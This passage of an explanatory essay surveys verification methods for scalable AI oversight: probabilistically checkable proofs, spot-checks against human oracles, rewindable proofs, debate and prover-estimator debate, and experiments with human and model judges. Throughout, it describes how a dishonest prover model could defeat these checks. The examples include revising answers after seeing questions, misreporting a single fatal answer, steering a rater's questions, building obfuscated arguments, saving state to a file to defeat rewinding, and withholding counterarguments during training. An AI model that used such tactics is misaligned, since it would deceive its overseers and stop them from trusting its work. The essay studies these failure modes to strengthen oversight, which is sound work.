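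In *The Tale of the PCP Theorem*, Moshkovitz outlines how the original approach does this with polynomials and sum-check. The prover encodes the proof as the values of a polynomial in several variables, so that the proof is valid only if the values of a related polynomial add up to zero. The prover then writes tables of the partial sums for every random number the verifier could draw. The verifier draws its numbers and looks up the answers instead of asking the prover for them. For a sum of a million terms, arranged as six variables with ten values each, Moshkovitz's formula gives 79 places to read. Further rounds of encoding reduce this to a constant number.

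A dishonest prover could fill the tables with numbers that do not come from any polynomial of low degree. Arora explains that it wouldn't help to require many copies of every line, so that a bad line would appear everywhere, because the prover could hand over a text that breaks this rule. The format therefore needs its own random checks. One of the simplest checks tests whether a table f is linear, meaning that f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v) for all u and v. The verifier picks u and v at random and reads the three entries in this equation. If the table differs from every linear table in at least 20% of its entries, it fails this check at least 10% of the time. A table with fewer errors may pass, but it is so close to one linear table that the verifier can tell which one it should be.

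In 2005, Irit Dinur found a different proof that repeatedly transforms the list of constraints. Each transformation at least doubles the share of constraints that any attempted proof must violate, until that share reaches a fixed level. Ten transformations can raise it from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Each transformation also lengthens the list by a constant factor. If that factor were three, ten transformations would make the list 59,049 times as long.

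| Type of proof | What the prover supplies | What the verifier reads | Chance of accepting a false claim | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP certificate | A text of polynomial length | All of it | None | "A schedule without conflicts exists" |
| PCP | A longer, encoded text | As few as three bits | About 1/2 for three bits, less for more | The same |
| Interactive proof | Answers to random questions | Every answer | Tiny, with a large enough field or enough repetition | "No schedule without conflicts exists" |

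### Why prose does not fit

Arora warns journal editors that the method needs proofs written in a formal system, because computers do not understand English. Models now handle English well, but the method still cannot check whether a report's claims about the world are true. Goldreich explains that these proofs apply to self-contained claims, whose wording includes everything that determines whether they are true. The claim that leakage fell by 12% is not self-contained, because its truth depends on what happened in the pipes, and encoding the report cannot add that information.

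A claim about a database comes closer. Suppose the water company has 2²⁰ (about a million) household bills and claims that they average £412. Sum-check can confirm the total in 20 rounds, but in the last step the verifier needs one value of the polynomial that encodes the bills. That value is a weighted total of all the bills, with weights that depend on the random numbers, so someone the verifier trusts must have gone through every bill.

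A regulator who receives the bills as the company issues them could choose the random numbers in secret, keep a running weighted total and throw the bills away. A plain running total would be enough to check the average, but the weighted total also lets the regulator check the answer to a question that nobody had thought of at the time, such as the sum of the squares of the bills, which helps to show how much they vary. The regulator can use the weighted total for only one conversation with the company, because the questions reveal the secret numbers.

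Sum-check also requires evaluating g at inputs that have no meaning in the original problem. In the first example, x₁ was originally either 0 or 1, but the verifier needed g at x₁ = 37. A formula can supply that value. If g were a rater's opinion of whether a passage is fair, no passage would correspond to 37 and the rater would have nothing to judge, so proofs about computations that consult people need other methods.

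The encoding also makes proofs long and unreadable. According to *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, size is one barrier to practical use, though the encoded proofs have become much shorter. The best formats now produce proofs of length roughly n(log n)ᶜ, where n is the length of the original proof and c is a constant. For a million-bit proof, log n is about 20, so if c were 3, the encoded proof would be about 8,000 times longer. A reader could not learn why the theorem is true from three bits of such a proof.

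In 2002, Arora gave the example of an imaginary proof of the Riemann hypothesis, several thousand pages long, that would take years to check. When a real formal proof appeared in 2026, a program read all of it in a few minutes, so nobody needed a PCP. The PCP theorem saves the most work when reading takes the most effort, but people make poor verifiers because the job requires exact arithmetic. In the schedule example, the numbers have about 28 digits, and one slip would make a true claim fail. Even Freivalds' test can reject a correct product if its entries have been rounded, and a verifier who ignores small differences will also miss small errors.

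### What a rater can still use

A rater can still make the prover commit to its answers before the prover sees the questions. In the sum-check example, a prover that claimed 5 and knew the verifier would draw 37 could send 60 + 87x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 207, which is 5 modulo 101, and its value at 37 is 47 modulo 101, the same as the honest polynomial's. For the same reason, a PCP must be written down before the prover knows which bits the verifier will read. If the prover could see which three bits the verifier wanted before choosing their values, it could always choose values that satisfied the constraint. A rater should save the report and its evidence before asking about them, so that the model can't revise page 31 to fit a question about page 88.

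The questions also have to stay unpredictable as the conversation continues, because a model's answers can lead a rater towards the parts of a report that the model can defend. Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect of this on Freivalds' test. If the conversation determines r four times out of five and r is random otherwise, the upper bound on the probability that a wrong C passes a trial rises from 50% to 90%. Reducing that probability to below 5% then takes 29 trials instead of 5. As in a spot-check, a rater can still follow up on suspicious answers if a fixed share of the questions stays random.

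Redundancy can make errors in ordinary documents easier to see. Suppose the report has a table of leakage in five regions over twelve months, with a total for each region and each month. If one of the 60 figures is wrong and the totals are right, the figures won't add up to the total for that region or the total for that month, so a reader can tell which figure is wrong. A program can check all 17 totals at once, whereas checking the 60 figures against the original readings would take two hours at two minutes each.

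But a model that writes the whole table can change the totals to fit the false figure. A PCP rules this out because a false claim has no encoding that passes most of the checks, but a false account of a company's leakage can be perfectly consistent. Redundancy is therefore more useful when the prover doesn't control all the sources, for example when the rater can compare the company's figures with those the regulator collected separately.

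Complexity theorists have also studied verifiers who question two provers separately. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes how a verifier can ask them about related facts and look for contradictions. A rater could try this with two copies of a model that share no memory of the conversation, asking one for last year's leakage and this year's, and the other for the percentage change. Conflicting answers would show that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because two copies of the same model can easily make the same mistake.

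## Checking work that rests on human judgement

Suppose a model drafts a contract with 400 clauses and claims that a company's lawyer would approve it. If the lawyer needs ten minutes to judge each clause, checking the claim directly takes about 67 hours, far too long for one training label. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask in *How to Avoid Debate* whether a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier who consults the lawyer about only a few clauses.

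An ordinary program could do most of the work of judging the contract by asking the lawyer 400 questions and combining the answers by fixed rules. The lawyer is then an oracle, a source that the program can question but nobody can inspect. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle.

Sum-check can't verify such a program, because the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about inputs that don't correspond to any clause. If the lawyer made up an answer, it almost certainly wouldn't fit the polynomial the protocol needs.

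A result about proofs relativises if it stays true when the prover and the verifier can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, since Richard Chang and six colleagues proved in 1994 that the two classes differ when the oracle's answers are random. When the oracle stands for a person's judgement, such as a lawyer's, a method that worked only for certain oracles would need some description of how that person decides, and nobody has one. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, whom Chen and colleagues quote, therefore consider a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

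### When the outcome depends on every answer

No method can do this for every program. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that for some programs that take t steps and consult a random oracle, the number of times the verifier queries the oracle must grow in proportion to t, even if it exchanges many messages with the prover.

To see why, suppose the contract passes only if the lawyer would approve every clause, and that the lawyer would approve them all. An honest prover can then always convince the verifier, who asks the lawyer about at most 40 of the 400 clauses. However the verifier picks them, at least one clause has no more than a 10% chance of being picked. Say this is clause 217, which lets the supplier raise its prices at any time.

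Now suppose a different lawyer would reject clause 217 but agrees with the first about everything else. The claim is now false, but a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and substitute "approve" whenever the program consults the lawyer about clause 217. Unless the verifier asks about that clause, it sees the same conversation as before. It therefore accepts the false claim at least 90% of the time. To lower that rate to 5%, the verifier would have to ask about 380 clauses.

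The cheating prover does no more work than the honest one, so the result holds even if cheating provers have limited computing power. Barbara and colleagues need a more careful argument because their definition of soundness averages over all random oracles, but that argument also changes an answer the verifier did not read.

### Outcomes that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the programs they consider. They call a program ε-robust if its outcome stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When changing an early answer also changes later questions, the definition counts only answers that are wrong for the questions the program actually asked.

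Suppose the contract passes if the lawyer would approve at least 360 clauses, and the lawyer would approve only 330. A prover who wants it to pass has to misreport at least 30 answers, or 7.5% of them. In general, if a program is ε-robust, any set of answers that leads to a false outcome contains more than a share ε of wrong ones. The chance that k random checks miss them all is below

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

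If at least 5% of the answers are wrong (ε = 0.05), 20 checks (1/ε) will find at least one wrong answer on average, but the chance of missing every one can be as high as 36%. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 40 here and lowers that maximum to 13%. It falls below 5% with 59 checks, the same number as in an audit with a tolerable rate of 5%, and below 1% with 90.

Random checks of the lawyer's answers don't show that the program reached the stated outcome from those answers. That part may also be too long for the verifier to repeat, especially if each answer affects what the program asks next. The protocol therefore has three parts:

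1. The prover runs the whole program, writes down every question and answer, and commits to the list by sending the verifier a short code computed from it.
2. The prover proves that it knows a list that matches the code, and that the program asks exactly these questions and reaches the claimed outcome if it receives these answers.
3. The verifier draws 2/ε positions at random, has the prover reveal those questions and answers, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

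The code in the first step comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one string is left. To reveal one of 400 entries later, the prover supplies the entry and nine other hashes, from which the verifier recomputes the final string. If the prover changed an answer after seeing which positions the verifier had drawn, the final string would be different.

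The second step can use a method Joe Kilian published in 1992, because it no longer involves the oracle. Whether a given list of answers leads the program to "pass" is an ordinary mathematical question, even if the lawyer never gave those answers. Only the third step needs the lawyer, who spends under seven hours on 40 clauses instead of 67 hours on all of them.

This protocol is sound only against provers that cannot break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give a version without that assumption, but it requires more work from the verifier. For oracles that are low-degree polynomials, they give a protocol that asks the oracle one question and doesn't need robustness. For a database such as the water company's bills, someone the verifier trusts could answer that question, but a lawyer can't do the same for opinions.

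The honest prover has already asked the lawyer all 400 questions, which is the expense the verifier wanted to avoid. In practice, a model would have to predict the lawyer's answers. If it predicts 98% of them correctly, it will pass all 40 checks only 45% of the time, even though that many errors would not change the outcome. The audit plan that allows two errors in 124 checks would pass it 55% of the time.

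### Restoring the prover to a saved state

A verifier who controls the computer running the prover has another way to stop the prover from changing its answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) introduces rewindable interactive proofs, in which the verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so its answer to the second cannot depend on the first.

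Suppose a prover claims that Ann, Ben and Cara, who have all quarrelled with one another, can sit at two tables with no two of them together. If the verifier asks where Ann and Ben sit in a single question, the prover can name different tables, as it can for any other pair. But if the verifier asks about Ann, restores the prover to the state saved before that question, and then asks about Ben, the prover has to place each guest without knowing who the other one is. Its answers then amount to a fixed seating plan, and every plan puts at least one of the three pairs at the same table. A verifier who picks the pair at random will therefore catch the lie at least a third of the time.

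Protocols with two provers who cannot communicate work in a similar way. Rewinding needs only one prover, but the guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the saved state. A model that wrote the first question to a file could read it while answering the second, unless the verifier restored the file too.

Guan and colleagues check work that consults an oracle by having the prover encode a record of the whole run, including the oracle's claimed answers, so that errors spread through the record as they do in a PCP. The prover keeps the record, and the verifier reads a few places in it, restoring the saved state before each read. The verifier also compares a random sample of the claimed answers with the oracle's own. As before, the number of questions to the oracle is proportional to 1/ε.

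This protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it needs no hash function. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. Avoiding the hash function also reduces the prover's work. On an ordinary calculation with no oracle, their prover ran about twice as fast as a leading system that uses a hash function, partly because theirs could work at a lower security level.

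### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The program ran it on many random sets of six pixels from one image, counted each prediction as a vote, and accepted a proposed digit if more than half of the votes were for it. Each vote takes one oracle gate, the part of the program that calls the oracle.

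They ran the protocol on 50 images, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false outcome. The table gives medians for some of the sizes they tried, and compares running times with the time needed to look up and count every vote.

| Oracle gates | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time, compared with direct evaluation | Prover's time, compared with direct evaluation |
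|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 76 | 4.0 times | 65 times |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2²⁶ (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

Verification took a median of about 76 questions, however many votes there were, but it was faster than direct evaluation only when there were at least about seven million oracle gates. Direct evaluation was unusually fast in this test because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, and looking up each vote took a fraction of a nanosecond. If every vote required a person or a large model, verification would be faster than direct evaluation with far fewer gates, though the prover would still need all 67 million answers. The timings also leave out saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state each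 time.

The number of questions stayed low because the votes were lopsided. The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32, so about four fifths of the votes were for the winning digit. Guan and colleagues had chosen images on which the classifier did well. On an image where only 59.4% of the votes were for the right digit, ε would be about 0.09, and reaching the same certainty would take 288 questions.

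The paper also notes that the verifier did not need a prover for this task. It could have drawn about as many votes at random as it checked in the protocol and seen which digit had the most. The protocol becomes necessary when a program processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the test programs did neither. The experiment therefore measures the protocol's overhead but doesn't include a task that requires the protocol.

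### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that work based on human judgement ought to be robust, because people make mistakes and an outcome that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They leave open which real tasks are robust in this sense.

Even a simple vote can be hard to spot-check when the result is close. If a contract needs the lawyer to approve 360 clauses and the lawyer would approve only 359, one wrong answer reverses the outcome. A rater can deal with this by requiring a margin, such as having the prover claim at least 380 approvals. If the lawyer would really approve fewer than 360 clauses, at least 21 of the claimed answers are wrong. That is more than 5% of them, so 59 random checks will find a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. Passing the checks then supports the weaker claim that the lawyer would approve at least 360 clauses.

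Some well-known summaries of human judgement are much more fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change which model came first. With ε that small, 2/ε is about 67,000 checks.

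Rankings from MT-bench, a similar comparison, were notably more robust, probably because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. Robustness also depends on the gap between the models' scores, so a claim that a model is among the top ten may be robust even if a claim that it is the best is not.

A rater has to know ε, or a lower limit for it, to decide how many checks to make. Guan and colleagues could calculate it exactly because they had every vote. Huang and colleagues looked for the most influential votes, removed them and recalculated the ranking. This method can prove that a ranking is fragile, but it may miss some combinations of votes, so it can't prove that a ranking is robust.

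The contract with one fatal clause is not robust at all. If clause 217 lets the supplier raise its prices at any time, the company shouldn't sign, however good the other 399 clauses are. The prover can hide this by misreporting only one answer in 400. The same is true of a security review with one exploitable flaw, or a list of prescriptions with one lethal dose.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people, could make many tasks robust. This works well against honest mistakes. If five lawyers each independently misjudge a clause 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But a dishonest prover can choose which answers to misreport. Five lawyers judging 400 clauses give 2,000 answers, and misreporting three of the five about clause 217 is enough to change the outcome. That is 0.15% of the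 answers, compared with 0.25% (one answer in 400) with a single lawyer, so the verifier would need more checks.

A fatal clause is less of a problem if the lawyer signs each judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies oracles that attach to every answer a digital signature that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. The prover can then give a short proof that it holds 400 signed approvals and that the program accepts the contract based on them. The verifier doesn't have to consult the lawyer, and the program doesn't have to be robust. The proof can also keep the contract secret.

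The verifier has to trust the lawyer to sign only genuine judgements and to keep the signing key safe. The lawyer also has to read all 400 clauses, so signatures save no expert time on a contract that only one rater will check. They make more sense when many people will rely on the same judgements.

All these protocols also require someone to write down the program, including which questions to ask the lawyer and how to combine the answers. If nobody can say which questions would settle whether a contract serves the company's interests, the verifier has no program to check. Chen and colleagues list tasks like this among their open problems.

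## Letting an opponent point to the error

If one clause in a contract of 400 is fatal, a lawyer who checks 40 clauses at random will miss it nine times in ten. A second model that had read the whole contract could point to clause 217, and the lawyer would need to judge only that clause. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of supervision, called debate, in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker model judges between them, and training rewards the winner. The second model therefore has an incentive to expose an error, and the judge doesn't have to search for it.

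### Checking one gate out of 1,024

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Its basic method is cross-examination, in which one model writes out a whole computation and a rival points to one faulty step.

Take a circuit of 1,024 logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A model called Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0, and a rival called Bob disputes this.

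1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the final gate, Bob can name that one instead.
3. The verifier reads the number of the gate Bob named, then Alice's values for its two inputs and its output, and decides who is right.

Ten bits are enough to number the gates, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose Bob writes 1010111100, which is 700 in binary. In the circuit diagram, gate 700 is an AND gate fed by gates 212 and 655. Alice wrote 1 for both of those and 0 for gate 700, which should be 1, so Bob wins. The verifier has read 13 bits, 10 from Bob and 3 from Alice.

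If Alice's claim is false, Bob can always name a gate whose recorded output doesn't follow from its inputs, because if every output did, the whole record would be correct, including the final output. If the claim is true and Alice's record is correct, every gate Bob names will pass the check. The verifier therefore never errs when the side that is right plays well, whereas a verifier that checked one random gate would find a single error with probability 1/1,024.

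Doubling the circuit's size adds only one bit to what the verifier reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every problem that an efficient debate can decide, meaning one with a polynomial-length transcript and a polynomial-time judge. Alice also writes out the judge's computation, and Bob points to a wrong step in it. If the input has n bits, the judge's computation has at most about nᵏ gates for some fixed k, so the verifier reads about k log₂ n + 3 bits. For a million-bit input and k = 2, that is about 43 bits.

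The converse also holds, so the problems that need only a logarithmic number of queries are exactly those that efficient debate can decide. This class, called PSPACE/poly, contains every problem an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input.

The verifier can't do much better than this. If it reads b bits, choosing each based on the ones before, it can reach fewer than 2ᵇ different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the verifier must therefore read at least 20 bits.

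### One question for the lawyer

A count of bits does not measure how long a person would spend on each one, and the 2026 paper leaves questions of human judgement as an open problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already studied debates in which the verifier can consult a person.

In the contract example, Alice writes out the whole run of the program that judges the contract, including a prediction of the lawyer's answer on every clause. Bob then points to one step he says is wrong. The verifier repeats the step if it is arithmetic, or asks the lawyer if it is a predicted answer, such as the one about clause 217. This check takes ten minutes instead of 67 hours. The program also doesn't have to be robust, which it must be when a single prover faces random checks.

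The general theorem covers any program of T steps that consults a person whose answers are fixed. The honest side needs only about T log T steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to the person doesn't grow with the length of the program. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest models and the verifier can do their part with a reasonable amount of computation. The verifier can also question separate copies of each model, so that Alice can't adjust one answer to fit another.

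Real people's answers vary, so in a second theorem Alice predicts probabilities. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the verifier polls raters, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

This version needs many more human judgements. The number grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the outcome. For a contract that fails if any clause fails, K can be as high as 400. If the chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9% for every clause, the contract's chance falls to 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. The constants are also large. Even for K = 1, the protocol as printed polls about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because it has to measure the share of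 each answer to within 1/600. The theorem shows that the human time needed does not grow with the length of the work, but it can still be impractically large.

### An opponent who can find the flaw

Both papers assume that one side argues for the truth and can find the other's mistake. If Alice is wrong and Bob names the wrong gate, the verifier accepts a false claim. The 2026 paper gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. The 2023 paper gives the honest side ordinary computing power but requires Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could have checked, so Bob can check the steps one at a time.

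Bob also has to try to find the error. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that a model might avoid using certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

A capable opponent could even help a rater find omissions. In the water company report, Bob could quote the words "In our northern region" that Alice cut from the sentence about leakage, or the note on page 88 about the new method of estimating it. A program can confirm that the words are there, and the rater reads one note instead of the whole annual report. But Bob could miss the note, so the rater can't conclude from his silence that Alice left nothing out.

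### Obfuscated arguments

When an argument is too long to write out in full, debaters can search it recursively. Alice splits a claim into parts, Bob picks the part that seems wrong, and Alice splits that part again, until a judge can check what is left. If Alice splits each part in half, twenty splits are enough to narrow a million steps down to one, provided that Bob knows each time which half contains the error.

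In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that Bob often doesn't. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that quick tests show to be composite but that nobody had factored. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, and splits the claim in two:

1. No number from 2 to X divides it.
2. No number between X and its square root divides it.

Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he could always tell, about a thousand rounds of splitting would reveal a factor. But he can only guess, and after a few rounds he will usually have guessed wrong at least once. In an obfuscated argument like this one, both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

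Bob could tell the judge there must be an error somewhere. But when Bob gives an honest proof that the quick test works, Alice can say the same about his proof. The judge then sees two long arguments, and almost every step anyone checks in either of them is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because a judge might see that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To construct one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After ten such claims, a debater defending a wrong answer has probably relied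 on several false claims without knowing which they are.

Honest arguments in these debates were also long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side. If an argument depends on 60 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 55% chance of being right.

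Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random searching would find any flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. That is close to the robustness a single prover needs. They also noted that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they cannot write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

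### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a later protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next claim to split, and in the last round a person judges whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she named the wrong direction. In earlier rounds, the scoring compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply.

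Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, one of which contains the smaller factor. Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor, and he gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. Suppose also that someone could now check a range. If Alice picked one at random and called Bob's estimate too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. She can profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the factor is. Because Bob says that one range contains a factor, his estimates imply that the original claim is certainly false.

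The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has ten steps, all necessary and all true. Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 90% chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each step.

The protocol therefore promises to accept only stable arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call a step of an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε,

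when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε.

This definition corrects the 2025 version, which used conditional probabilities. The main theorem of that version contained an error, which three researchers found and fixed after joining the project.

In the ten-step argument, making one random step fail changes each step with probability 0.1 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 10. For the same reason, ρ is 400 for the contract with 400 necessary clauses. If the contract needs only 360 approvals and the lawyer would give 380, at least 21 of those 380 have to change to reverse the outcome, so ρ is 380/21, or about 18. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of those would remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

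If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can guarantee herself a minimum reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward close to zero, whether or not her argument is stable. Unstable arguments can therefore cause the protocol to reject true claims, but they don't make it more likely to accept false ones.

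These guarantees may be hard to use in training. The proof constructs a suitable Bob using the right answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The computing power Bob needs also grows steeply with the number of subclaims per round. Over d rounds, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal, or about a million for ρ = 4 and d = 10.

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. The difficulty was to accept honest arguments that look obfuscated, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. That comment was about the 2025 definition, but the corrected one still does badly with long arguments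 in which every step is necessary. The 2026 paper suggests models might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game on questions about long passages, with larger models judging the final subclaims. The game turned into guesswork. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it had the passage. The small prover earned mostly negative rewards and hardly changed during training. In the sample debate, its subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

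Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, and deny that scale alone explains it. But their models could not split a claim into relevant parts, which makes them a poor test of this view. The experiment also did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Kenton and colleagues had more success with a simpler form of debate, which reduced reward hacking in their mathematics experiments.

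### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned at random and the judge can ask questions. In studies by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, debaters could read and quote from a passage that the judge could not see, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it. In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the mistakes human judges made with consultancy in the 2023 study arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted.

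Verified quotations were probably important here, because a judge who can't see the passage has no other way to tell a real quotation from an invented one. But single advisers could quote the passage too, so debate's advantage over consultancy doesn't measure how much verification contributed. Measuring that would require running the same debates with and without verification.

The hidden passage also makes these results hard to apply to a rater who has the documents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the hidden passage an artificial barrier and notes that most positive findings depend on it. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently outperform having the judges answer directly.

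Two newer studies tested people on factual claims without relying on a hidden passage. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about unfamiliar technologies, and chose judges so that about half began with a wrong general belief about the topic.

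| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues gave reference sources to both the debaters and the single adviser, so access to sources doesn't explain the ten-point difference. Having an opponent seems to have made judges less likely to be talked out of correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

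The comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser argues for a false answer. Across all the groups that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, an adviser that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would beat debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing debate with an adviser that is not forced to argue for false answers. But training can make an adviser less truthful, and a rater cannot know how often that adviser is right.

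Carro and colleagues' 16-point gain is statistically significant, but their debate group started ten points below the group with a single adviser and finished only nine points above it. If the groups had 92 and 80 people, as the percentages suggest, a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Judges who read a debate and then answered a related question improved from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was not significant.

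When model judges were given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Pooling human judgements helped more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups took a weighted vote.

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still learn something false from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a transcript can mislead through its framing even when every statement in it is accurate.

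In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes argued that experiments should use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and should test whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline. By that standard, even 70.1% accuracy is low. If judges make mistakes equally often on true and false claims, they are only about 2.3 times (0.70/0.30) as likely to approve a true claim as a false one. The ratio for polish was 2 before training.

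## When the checker makes mistakes

Most of the protocols described so far assume that the verifier performs each check correctly. The debate experiments showed that people and model judges often make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues include such mistakes in their mathematical model. Their verifier is a person who performs each check correctly with probability at least c and can do only a limited number of checks before tiring.

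In Zhang and colleagues' conference schedule example, the organizer draws a requirement at random and compares its entries with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict that breaks one of ten requirements, it passes a perfectly executed check with probability at most q = 0.9. They call q a false-pass bound.

A fallible organizer catches the conflict only by drawing the broken requirement and also comparing the entries correctly. The chance of both is at least c(1 − q), so a bad schedule passes with probability at most

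q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

If c is 0.9, q̄ is 0.91. The organizer keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄, or about 1.1, and a single failure ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organizer accepts only when the value reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which takes 32 passes in a row. If the organizer gives up before then, they reject the schedule.

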